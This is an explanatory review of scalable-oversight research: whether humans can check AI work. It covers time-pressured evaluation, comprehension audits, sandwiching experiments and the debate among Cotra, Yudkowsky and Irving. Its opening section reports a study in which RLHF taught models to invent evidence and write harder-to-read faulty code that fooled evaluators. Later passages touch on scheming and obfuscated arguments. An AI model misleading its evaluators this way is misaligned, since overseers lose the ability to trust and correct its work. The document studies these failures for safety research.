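People in a hurry make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's work under time pressure, before and after the model's RLHF training. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run the program and write tests for it.

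The researchers trained the model with automatic substitutes for these people, as developers usually do, because collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much. For the reading task, they trained one version on a general signal learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots, and another on a task-specific signal that imitated people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

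Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three cases, but the work was hardly more correct, and the people checking it became less accurate.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general signal | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific signal | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
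| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific signal, the evaluators did worse than chance, though they worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. The model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping its arguments for wrong answers consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their tests, all of which these programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct work instead, it misled people far less.

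Nobody repeated the judgments without a time limit, so the study does not show that more time would have solved the problem. The task-specific signal was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit, so training can exploit weaknesses other than haste. Still, people without time limits had set the correct answers for the reading task, which suggests that the evaluators could have avoided many of their mistakes. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and developers have had two years since then to improve their reward signals.

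The result means that a company's reviewers may become less accurate as the system learns what they approve. The students caught about 70% of faulty programs before training and 52% after. If the twenty reviewers caught harmful changes at the same rates, their chance of catching at least one of the five in a day would be 11% before training and 8% after, compared with the ideal 15%, even though they would read just as many changes.

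### The oversight gap in AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, which adds to the work that needs checking but also provides new tools for checking it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. This is broader than the volume gap, because oversight may fall short for lack of time, knowledge or anything else. The paper counts oversight as achieved only to the extent that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it. So a company with plenty of capable staff can still have a large oversight gap if it decides that checking is too expensive.

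Automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. They may also free researchers from routine coding, although the researchers could use that time to develop more capabilities rather than for oversight. But automated researchers produce more experiments and code per hour, and people who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice a mistake. A company may also employ fewer researchers just as each decision becomes more consequential.

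Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measurements to find out which effects are stronger. The most direct measure of the gap is the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. If lightly checked code had no more defects than similar code that was carefully checked, the company could reasonably check less. They rate this as one of the more laborious measurements to set up, because the company has to label its work and trace each defect back to the review that work received. Recording how researchers spend their time is easier, but it doesn't distinguish distracted reading from careful work.

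### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is beyond expert understanding. They looked for signs of this in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers left per thousand lines reviewed had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

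If a reviewer wrote the same number of comments on 183% more code, the rate of comments would fall to about 35% of its earlier level, so the figures are compatible with reviewers working as hard as before on nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments might also mean that AI tools had already removed the routine mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline suggests reduced attention. The share of changes that received any human review was much steadier, staying at about 80% for changes without signs of AI, so counting reviews alone would have hidden most of the decline.

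Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for the work understand it. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research or code and call the team to a meeting at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains how the work is designed, why they made their choices and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If the team fails, the company pauses releases that depend on the work until the team can show that they understand it.

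A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a proportion f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The twenty code reviewers have a much harder task because they are looking for five bad changes in 10,000, and they would have to check about 6,000 to have a 99% chance of including one. A company can therefore use audits to learn that its staff are losing track of their work, but audits are a poor way to find a single act of sabotage.

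Bodkin and colleagues have not piloted the proposal, the grading standards need refinement, and few independent organisations have people expert enough to conduct the audits. The proposal also conflicts with how some developers already work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase in mind. An audit would require somebody to understand each important part under review, though no one person would need the complete picture. The conflict is over whether good automated checks and quick reversals can make up for losing that understanding. Low reversal rates cannot settle this, because understanding matters most when a problem is not yet visible.

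### A conference with too many papers

Academic reviewers face the same problem. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers but still received 1,665.

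The committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reports, each member is responsible for about 50, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Members can ask outside experts for help, but those experts may also be reviewing for other conferences with the same problem. For example, submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000. STOC also can't let the queue grow, because its call for papers set a deadline of 2 November and STOC promised decisions by 1 February. Any shortage of reviewers therefore means that each paper gets less attention.

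Some of the new rules aim to reduce the number of papers, and others aim to make each one easier to assess. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, which the committee hopes will make authors more willing to stand behind their work. This also makes reviewers without conflicts of interest easier to find. Reviewers may use language models to check proofs and earlier research, but they remain responsible for the verdict.

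Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Watching every video once would take the committee about 700 hours, or seven hours per member, which is far less than checking 1,665 papers would take.

Like a comprehension audit, the video is a quick test of whether a person understands the work. It is easier to pass than an audit because authors can rehearse and nobody asks them questions. It could also exclude a correct and important proof that its authors explain badly. STOC's difficulty is largely a volume gap, since committee members are experts who could probably judge most of these papers given enough time. Rejecting a paper because of its video saves a reviewer time, but the reviewer has judged only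 whether the authors understand the proof and still does not know whether it is correct.

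## Which gaps do experiments with expert questions reproduce?

Unlike STOC's reviewers, researchers who study oversight can choose work whose correctness is already known, and most use questions with an answer key. In an expert-question experiment, non-experts try to answer questions that specialists can answer, usually with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. How much we can learn about future overseers from the result depends on why the non-experts found the questions hard.

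### Exam questions and five-minute stories

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI and assigned five to each of two tasks. Each participant answered 100 four-option questions with a chatbot's help, then another 100 without it. The chatbot, a language model with 52 billion parameters, often made mistakes.

One task used MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. In one question, a deed limits the buyer of farmland to building single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant must say whether this restriction is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a negative covenant or a covenant for quiet enjoyment. Someone who doesn't know these terms can't work out the answer by thinking harder, and the rules banned web searches. The task therefore mostly imitates a knowledge gap, although some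 questions also require calculation.

The other task used stories from QuALITY, the dataset behind the later debates about hidden stories. The questions need no special knowledge, and in earlier research readers without a time limit answered 93.5% of them correctly. With five minutes per story and no help, Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 48.6%. This is a volume gap on the scale of a single question, because the participants could have checked the answer but lacked the time.

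| Who answered | Exam questions | Five-minute stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The 90% is an estimate by MMLU's creators of what a committee of specialists would score.)

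People working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tasks. The largest gain over people alone was on the stories, where the combined vote, which gave more weight to confident answers, rose from 50% to 86%.

Participants learned to trust the model's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text to see whether it was real. On the exam questions, they had no text to search, and the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80% but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%.

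One participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant sensibly restarted the conversation for each option and asked the model whether it was true. The model answered that democratic leadership had produced the most work and that authoritarian leadership had not. The participant chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian". Asking again exposes a model that is guessing, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake each time.

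Bowman and colleagues excluded two of the ten participants from the results because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, far above the other participants and the model. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. If so, the exclusions support this reading of the two tasks, since someone who already had the facts or the reading speed hardly needed the model. The published gains apply only to people who have the gap, and they don't show whether the model's advice harmed the strongest participants.

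Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a future overseer would not. This feedback let them find out which methods worked, but it seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Did the participants catch the model's mistakes?

A person and a model can do well together without the person ever noticing that the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found signs of this on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, we might expect longer conversations to end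 in right answers more often.

Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler strategy that would explain much of the gain. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If people who don't know an answer guess among four options, a score of 57% means that they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they recognise which ones they know, and the model is right on 57% of the others. Their score together would be

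0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is almost exactly what people scored with the model. The calculation is generous in one respect, because questions that people don't know are probably harder for the model too. On the other hand, participants could get better answers out of the model than it gave when asked directly.

Long conversations may have been linked to wrong answers because hard questions lead to both, even if every extra message helped. The reanalysis therefore shows only that the scores can be explained without assuming that cross-examination helped, not that it was useless. For the stories, however, the reanalysis found the same average number of messages before right and wrong answers. Participants could check the model's claims about the stories against the text, much as judges of the hidden-story debates could rely on verified quotations.

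People who answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest can improve on the model's score only while they know things it does not. If the model in the calculation were right 95% of the time, the same person would raise the score by about two points. If all the model's mistakes were on questions the person couldn't answer, the gain would be zero.

### Two experiments with fewer easy answers

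Recchia and colleagues then ran a study in which participants would rarely know the answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had already answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants made a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again.

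Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or about 38%. Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they would have had to correct 54% of its mistakes to offset those rejections.

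The 72 successes also overstate how often people found an error. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong beforehand. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Those 40 cases are about a fifth of all the cases where there was a mistake to find.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Accuracy gives equal weight to wrongly rejecting an answer and wrongly accepting one. But the hospital might gladly send back several sound changes to stop one that deletes a safety alert, so a method that helps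 mainly when the model is wrong could still be worth using.

The first study gave people a median of only seven minutes per question and no outside sources. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

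Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less then. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in a second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who confirms any part of the AI's argument may take this as support for its conclusion.

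One of the Lojban questions shows how this can happen. It asks which of two sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both begin with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differ only in the verb. GPT-4's suggestions included checking the opening words. Someone who did so would find that GPT-4 had translated them correctly and might feel reassured, but the check could not help them choose between the answers. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help.

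Accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. A separate group of ten people, who searched without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, participants in the main study started only slightly above chance, and a search engine alone may have raised accuracy about as much as a search engine plus an adviser that was right three-quarters of the time.

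Bowman and colleagues' exam result is still good evidence that a person and a model can answer more questions together than either can alone. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because an overseer mainly has to recognise bad work when the model has the facts and the overseer does not. When Recchia and colleagues removed most of the participants' own knowledge, the person and model together no longer did better than the model alone. However, their studies used old models and questions with only two options. They also tested only simple forms of help, so a full debate might do better.

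### Is a question hard to recall or hard to reason through?

Both groups chose questions from specialised fields, but these may be hard for different reasons. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much a person or model must transform what they know to reach the answer, and treats the difference as a matter of degree.

A constructed example makes the difference easier to see. Iodine-131, a radioactive substance used to treat thyroid cancer, loses half its activity every eight days. An examiner can turn this into a question that is hard to recall:

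*A container of iodine-131 has 800 units of activity today. How much will it have in eight days: 100, 200, 400 or 600 units?*

The answer is 400, and anyone who knows the half-life will get it at once. The examiner can also put the half-life in the question and make the reasoning hard:

*Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days. A hospital receives 800 units today, 800 more in eight days and 800 more in sixteen days, and uses none of it. Staff measure the total every eight days. After the last delivery, on which day do they first measure less than 100 units?*

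By day 16 the first delivery has fallen to 200 units and the second to 400, so the total is 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,400. The total then falls to 700 on day 24, 350 on day 32, 175 on day 40 and 87.5 on day 48, so the answer is day 48. Someone who forgets that the earlier deliveries have already decayed will start from 2,400 and answer day 56.

| Test | Recall question | Reasoning question |
|---|---|---|
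| Supply the facts | The half-life makes the answer obvious. | Nothing changes, because the question already contains the facts. |
| Allow search | The half-life turns up in seconds. | A search for the half-life adds nothing. |
| Allow more time, without search | Someone who never learned the half-life is still stuck. | A careful person can keep track of all three deliveries. |
| Count the steps | One halving | Seven halvings and two additions |

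The difference also matters when an overseer checks a model's answer. If the model writes out its solution to the reasoning question, the overseer can check each line. But if its answer to the recall question uses an incorrect half-life of sixteen days, the overseer can check the arithmetic perfectly and still approve a wrong answer.

Suppose the examiner removes the half-life from the longer question. Someone who doesn't know it and also loses track of the deliveries will fail, even if given the half-life alone or an extra hour alone. With both, they would get the right answer, but a researcher who tried each separately might conclude that neither mattered. A thorough test therefore compares four conditions: no help, the facts, more time, and both.

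### What happened when researchers tried these tests

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models facts before each question. They extracted these facts as general statements from the written reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and removed anything that gave away the answer. If a weaker model then did better, it had probably lacked the facts or failed to recall them, but if it still failed, the likely cause was its reasoning.

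On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a small Qwen model scored 59% with facts from its own reasoning and 69% with facts from DeepSeek-R1. A version of the model trained further on mathematical reasoning scored 74% with the same facts, so reasoning accounted for some of the remaining errors. On LabBench, a set of questions about biological research, DeepSeek-R1's facts raised the Qwen model's score from 31% to 41%, but the version trained on mathematics did no better.

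A reader given a list of relevant facts also learns which facts are relevant. When Li and colleagues quizzed the original Qwen model on facts that its mathematics-trained version had used for MMLU-Pro, it answered about 82% correctly, but its score still rose from 59% to 64% when it received those facts instead of its own. The hospital overseer might likewise know that some drugs interact with simvastatin but not think of it while reading a software change. *SciVerse* (2025) includes a method that can separate missing knowledge from a failure to recall it. Each science problem has three versions: one with no background knowledge, one that names the knowledge required, and one that explains it. Someone who fails the first version but solves the second needed only a reminder.

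*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared a 2019 exam for medical students at Imperial College London with the 2020 exam, which moved online because of the pandemic and let students use the internet to look up answers. The median score rose from 76.7% to 94.7% on recall questions, and from 74.4% to 84.3% on questions that required students to understand or apply an idea. The overall rise is hard to interpret because the two years had different students and mostly different questions, and nobody supervised the online exam. The larger gain on recall questions is more informative, though students had only about a minute per question and might have found more with extra time.

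GPQA is a well-known set of questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. People may still fail such a question because they lack a fact, not because they can't do the reasoning. The fact may be in a textbook that isn't online, or the searcher may not know the technical term to type. To find out why people fail, a researcher has to give them the facts and see whether they can then answer.

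Li and colleagues found questions that depend on reasoning by varying how much models could think. From 15,567 science questions, they kept the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly when allowed little thinking but correctly when allowed much more. Human reviewers attributed 90% of the original mistakes in a sample to insufficient reasoning.

But extra thinking can also help a model remember. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that models did better when they could reason first, on questions that mostly asked for a single fact. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when it answered immediately. Recalling related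 facts before answering helped further. For language models, then, an improvement with more thinking doesn't prove that the question needed reasoning. People may also remember a name after a few minutes, but they can't recall a fact they never learned, however long they have.

Counting the steps needed to answer a question is the easiest test because it requires no experiment. One MMLU question, quoted in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), is what to call the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Answering it only requires remembering the term. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program trained on experts' labels to sort medical questions by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning. It classified only 32.8% of the questions in a range of biomedical tests as mainly reasoning. If that is typical, an experiment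 that draws on such tests will mostly reproduce a knowledge gap unless the researchers select the questions carefully.

The number of steps a question takes also depends on who answers it. A pharmacist may remember the answer to a dosing problem that a student has to calculate, so the same question can test recall in one person and reasoning in another. Researchers should therefore run these tests on people like those who will act as overseers in the experiment.

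### What a multiple-choice question leaves out

Participants answering a multiple-choice question know what to look for. In the exam question about the farmland deed, they choose which of four legal terms applies to one clause. A lawyer reviewing the deed for a client would have to notice that the clause mattered, and might find a more serious problem on another page. Overseers of AI systems mostly do work like the lawyer's. The hospital overseer, for example, will have to review a software change without a list of possible faults that includes the real one.

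The website experiment by Zhou and colleagues was more open-ended, but its evaluator still needed a list of what the user really wanted, which served as a kind of answer key.

An answer key also requires experts to agree on the answers. Recchia and colleagues had specialists check their questions on law and medicine, which is good practice for an exam but removes questions on which specialists would disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such disagreements will be common when people oversee AI safety research. Most oversight methods break a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But one part might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a newer model is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could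 undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

Exam questions are also independent of one another, so experiments that use them don't measure how links between parts of a task affect oversight. In the hospital, one change might assume that every order has a unique number, and a later change might let tablets reuse numbers. Each could look fine alone, so an overseer would have to remember the first while reading the second to notice the conflict. Links can also help an overseer, because a system that misrepresents one part of its work may contradict itself in another.

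Finally, participants in these experiments get through all the questions. At five minutes each, 100 questions about stories take a little over eight hours. The time limit makes each check worse, but participants don't have to choose which 97% of the work to leave unread. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

The table below compares these designs with others from earlier sections. "Main" marks the gap a design chiefly creates, "some" marks a gap that is present but hard to separate from the rest, and a dash means little or none. Knowledge gaps are the most common, probably because researchers can create one by hiding a text or choosing an obscure subject. The judgment gap is the hardest to create because researchers need experts with reliable intuition and a way to score people who lack it. Researchers could start such an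 experiment with the experts' verdicts on AI-written research papers, then ask non-experts to judge the same papers.

| Design | Knowledge | Reasoning | Judgment | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with a chatbot (Bowman and colleagues) | Main | Some | – | – |
| Stories with a five-minute limit (Bowman and colleagues) | Some, caused by the clock | – | – | Main, but for one item at a time |
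| Law, medicine and Lojban with an AI adviser (Recchia and colleagues) | Main | Some | – | – |
| Debates about hidden stories (Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues) | Main | – | – | – |
| Debates about unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | Main | – | – | – |
| Debates about physics problems (Barnes and Christiano) | Some | Main | – | – |
| Timed checks before and after a model's training (Wen and colleagues) | Some, caused by the clock | Some | – | Main, but for one item at a time |
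| Requirements for a website (Zhou and colleagues) | Some | – | Some | Some |
| Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero (Schut and colleagues) | – | Some | Main, but as students rather than overseers | – |

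## What do defenders and critics of these experiments disagree about?

In almost every experiment in the table, somebody could tell afterwards whether the judge was right. Since Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, people have argued about what such experiments can reveal about systems whose work nobody can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the proposal, and other readers responded to the published version. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, but he and Hubinger both had doubts about what the experiments would prove.

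### Does success carry over once no expert can check?

Cotra defends sandwiching mainly because it gives people practice. They will eventually have to supervise systems that are better than they are at nearly everything, and they will probably do it better if they have practiced. Engineers make much of their progress by building and improving prototypes, and sandwiching would let safety researchers do the same. Researchers would also be more likely to discover serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

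Cotra also thought the results might carry over directly to superhuman models. Suppose one set of tools helps beginners match the verdicts of people with some training, and helps those people match experts, in fields as different as medicine and programming. If nobody has built expert knowledge into the tools, Cotra saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better, even though experts might then be unable to mark the results.

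Yudkowsky replied that a method might succeed because of conditions that will not last. For example, the AI system in the experiment may be too weak to model human psychology in detail. The researchers may have searched only lightly for outputs that people rate highly, and a harder search might find outputs that fool the raters. The system may also face the same kind of situation in testing as in training, whereas a very capable system would change the world it operates in. Yudkowsky still saw some use in the experiments, but he wanted researchers to list such conditions before anyone claimed to have solved the problem.

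He also saw a use for having two groups of people. If a system can fool the non-experts but not the experts, the experts can tell whether an oversight method has really protected the non-experts. This works only if the system is not too capable and the researchers do not try too many times. The limit on attempts is easy to overlook. Suppose a bad method has a 5% chance of passing the experts' inspection by luck. If researchers try twenty bad methods, the chance that at least one passes is

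1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Researchers run this risk in the outer loop of sandwiching, when they revise a method after hearing from the experts. They can reduce it by saving some tasks for a single final test, which fits Bowman and colleagues' requirement that a method should work on the first attempt.

In 2021, Hubinger objected that researchers would have to do a lot of work specific to medicine to get a model to give good medical advice. He would rather they studied how to make a model tell the truth about everything it knows. Cotra answered that a call for honest models would attract work on errors that people can already spot, while the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than people do. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive, though he still expected some researchers to end up doing ordinary product engineering.

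By November 2025, Hubinger was working at Anthropic and had a more basic concern. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers can fix a fault if a person can read a record of what the model did and see what went wrong, but they lose this ability when the work is too complex or the faults are too subtle. He did not think models had reached that point. Developers sometimes needed AI help to review a long record, but only because the model was "doing a lot of stuff". On this account, overseers in 2025 mostly had a volume gap, so their success was weak evidence about how they would handle the other gaps. Jan Leike, another safety researcher, similarly describes current work in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* as "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

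The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later was far too long for anyone to review directly, but a computer could check it. People therefore still had a reliable verdict, unlike in the situation that worries Hubinger.

Irving, who helped invent debate, is also cautious about extrapolating. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, because people will no longer understand what the models are doing. All the data so far come from before that shift. Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, about this since 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers made it larger.

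Irving's counterexample is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the researchers also trained it to write poems, it readily wrote racist ones. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks AI companies rely on this too heavily.

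Irving is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky. The two debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions and anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He can therefore doubt that today's results will carry over and still believe researchers can find methods that work.

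Much of this disagreement is about the size of the gap. Cotra's claim about the tools covers a small step beyond the best experts, while Yudkowsky and Irving are mainly worried about a large one, so all three could be right. Researchers could learn more by testing the same method on judges who are further and further below the experts, such as specialists in a neighbouring field, then students, then schoolchildren. A gradual fall in accuracy would support Cotra, while accuracy that held up and then collapsed would make a phase shift more plausible.

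Yudkowsky could reasonably remain unconvinced by a steady fall, because weakening the judge does not make the system more capable. A schoolchild overseeing a chemistry model faces an enormous gap, but the model may still be bad at predicting what would fool the child. The test would also have to vary the system's abilities.

### Does the non-expert know what to ask for?

One reader of Cotra's proposal compared sandwiching to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner, who represents the non-expert, knows roughly what the contract should achieve but does not know the law. The lawyer represents the model and has the legal knowledge, but does not know what the owner wants. The expert would be a business owner who is also a lawyer. The reader expected this expert to end up with a much better contract, and thought that people had found no good solution to this problem in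 centuries of trying.

Suppose a bakery owner wants to rent a shop. The owner asks a lawyer to negotiate a low rent and a long lease, and gets both. Three years later the owner wants to sell the bakery and discovers that the lease does not allow a buyer to take over the shop. The lawyer could easily have negotiated a clause allowing this but did not know that the owner might sell. The owner did not mention the possibility because it had never occurred to them that a lease might forbid a transfer. They could have understood every clause and been right to approve each one, and still have signed a bad lease, because the clause they needed was missing.

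The same reader worried that projects that judge success entirely by human feedback will produce work that looks good to people without being good. Cotra agreed that the problem was serious but replied that sandwiching keeps the experts out of the training so that they can judge the result independently. Attempts at sandwiching might show researchers that they need new ideas and help them find some.

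Comparing the bakery owner with an owner who is also a lawyer sets a high standard, though it is the one sandwiching uses. Most people who hire a lawyer probably get a better contract than they would write alone. An AI system can also spend more time on the client than most lawyers can. It could ask the bakery owner a hundred short questions about their plans, or describe what would happen under the lease if the business failed, grew or changed hands. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar in their website experiment. Defenders can point out that the questions helped, while critics can point out that the document still missed 45% of the user's requirements.

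A second adviser might also help by looking for what the first has hidden. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted bills for New York's state government. Moses added clauses that gave him more power, and the legislators noticed them only after passing the bills. Irving thinks an equally skilled opponent could have defeated this tactic by pointing to the clauses. But Moses's clauses were in the text of the bills, whereas a rival lawyer who read the bakery's lease would not know that it lacked anything important unless somebody had asked whether the owner might sell.

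Another reader noted that medical advice, one of Cotra's main examples, is an easy case in one respect, because people broadly agree on how to judge it. People may disagree about what they want a powerful system to do, and a panel of experts cannot resolve that disagreement.

Defenders and critics disagree about what kind of gap overseers will face, and most expert-question experiments cannot settle this because the researchers have already decided what to ask. A better experiment would have real business owners negotiate leases with the help of an AI adviser. Owners who are also lawyers would negotiate leases for the same businesses, and graders who had interviewed the owners about their plans would compare the two sets without knowing who had negotiated which. If the leases were equally good, the lawyer analogy would be much weaker. If the owners were delighted with leases that the graders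 found seriously flawed, the critics' fear would be justified.

### Is a gap made by withholding help too artificial?

Another reader suggested an easier way to create a gap than finding real experts and non-experts. Researchers could take people who can do a task and give them too little time or withhold some of the relevant facts, as in the five-minute stories and the debates about hidden stories. The researchers then know exactly what the judge lacks and can restore it to see what difference it makes.

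The drawback is that the judge keeps every other ability. A judge who has not read a story still knows how stories work, and will usually recognise the sentence that settles a question when a debater quotes it. An overseer who doesn't know enough physics may not recognise the decisive evidence even when they see it. Michael and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own experiment.

How much this matters depends on which gap the experiment is meant to imitate. If overseers will mainly be short of time, as Shlegeris argues from the cost of checking, a time limit reproduces their situation. A hidden text is a reasonable stand-in for a large codebase that the overseer cannot read in full but can search for a quoted line. Neither design creates a judgment gap, because an expert who is in a hurry or has not seen a document still has years of practice.

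Irving defends small experiments on different grounds. He thinks they should focus on a particular obstacle that researchers expect to meet later, and he does not expect them to reproduce future conditions in miniature. His example is a set of debates about physics problems. Although the gap between judges and debaters was modest, the debates revealed obfuscated arguments, a difficulty that he thinks could affect any method in which models help supervise models.

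Failures like this probably carry over to larger capability gaps better than successes do. A trick that fools a judge slightly less capable than the AI should also fool one who is far less capable, but a method that works across a small gap may not work across a large one. Researchers still have to be sure that a failure came from the method and not from the models they tested it with. In 2023, human judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with consultancy, but a year later stronger AI debaters gave judges a clear advantage. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of rounds of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

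An experiment can also miss a failure because it is too small. Irving thinks this has happened with obfuscated arguments, and wants more studies with human participants and question sets chosen to provoke such arguments. If obfuscated arguments appeared in 2% of debates, a study of 50 debates would have a 36% chance of containing none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Even if one did appear, the researchers might mistake it for an ordinary error by the judge.

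Researchers could test the charge that these experiments are artificial by giving the same questions to two groups of judges: laypeople, and specialists who had too little time or lacked a key document. Each group would try debate, consultancy and working alone. If the methods ranked in the same order for both groups and failed on the same questions, researchers could use whichever kind of gap is cheaper to set up with more confidence. The critics would be right if laypeople accepted arguments that even hurried specialists dismissed.

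### What if the system is trying to mislead its judge?

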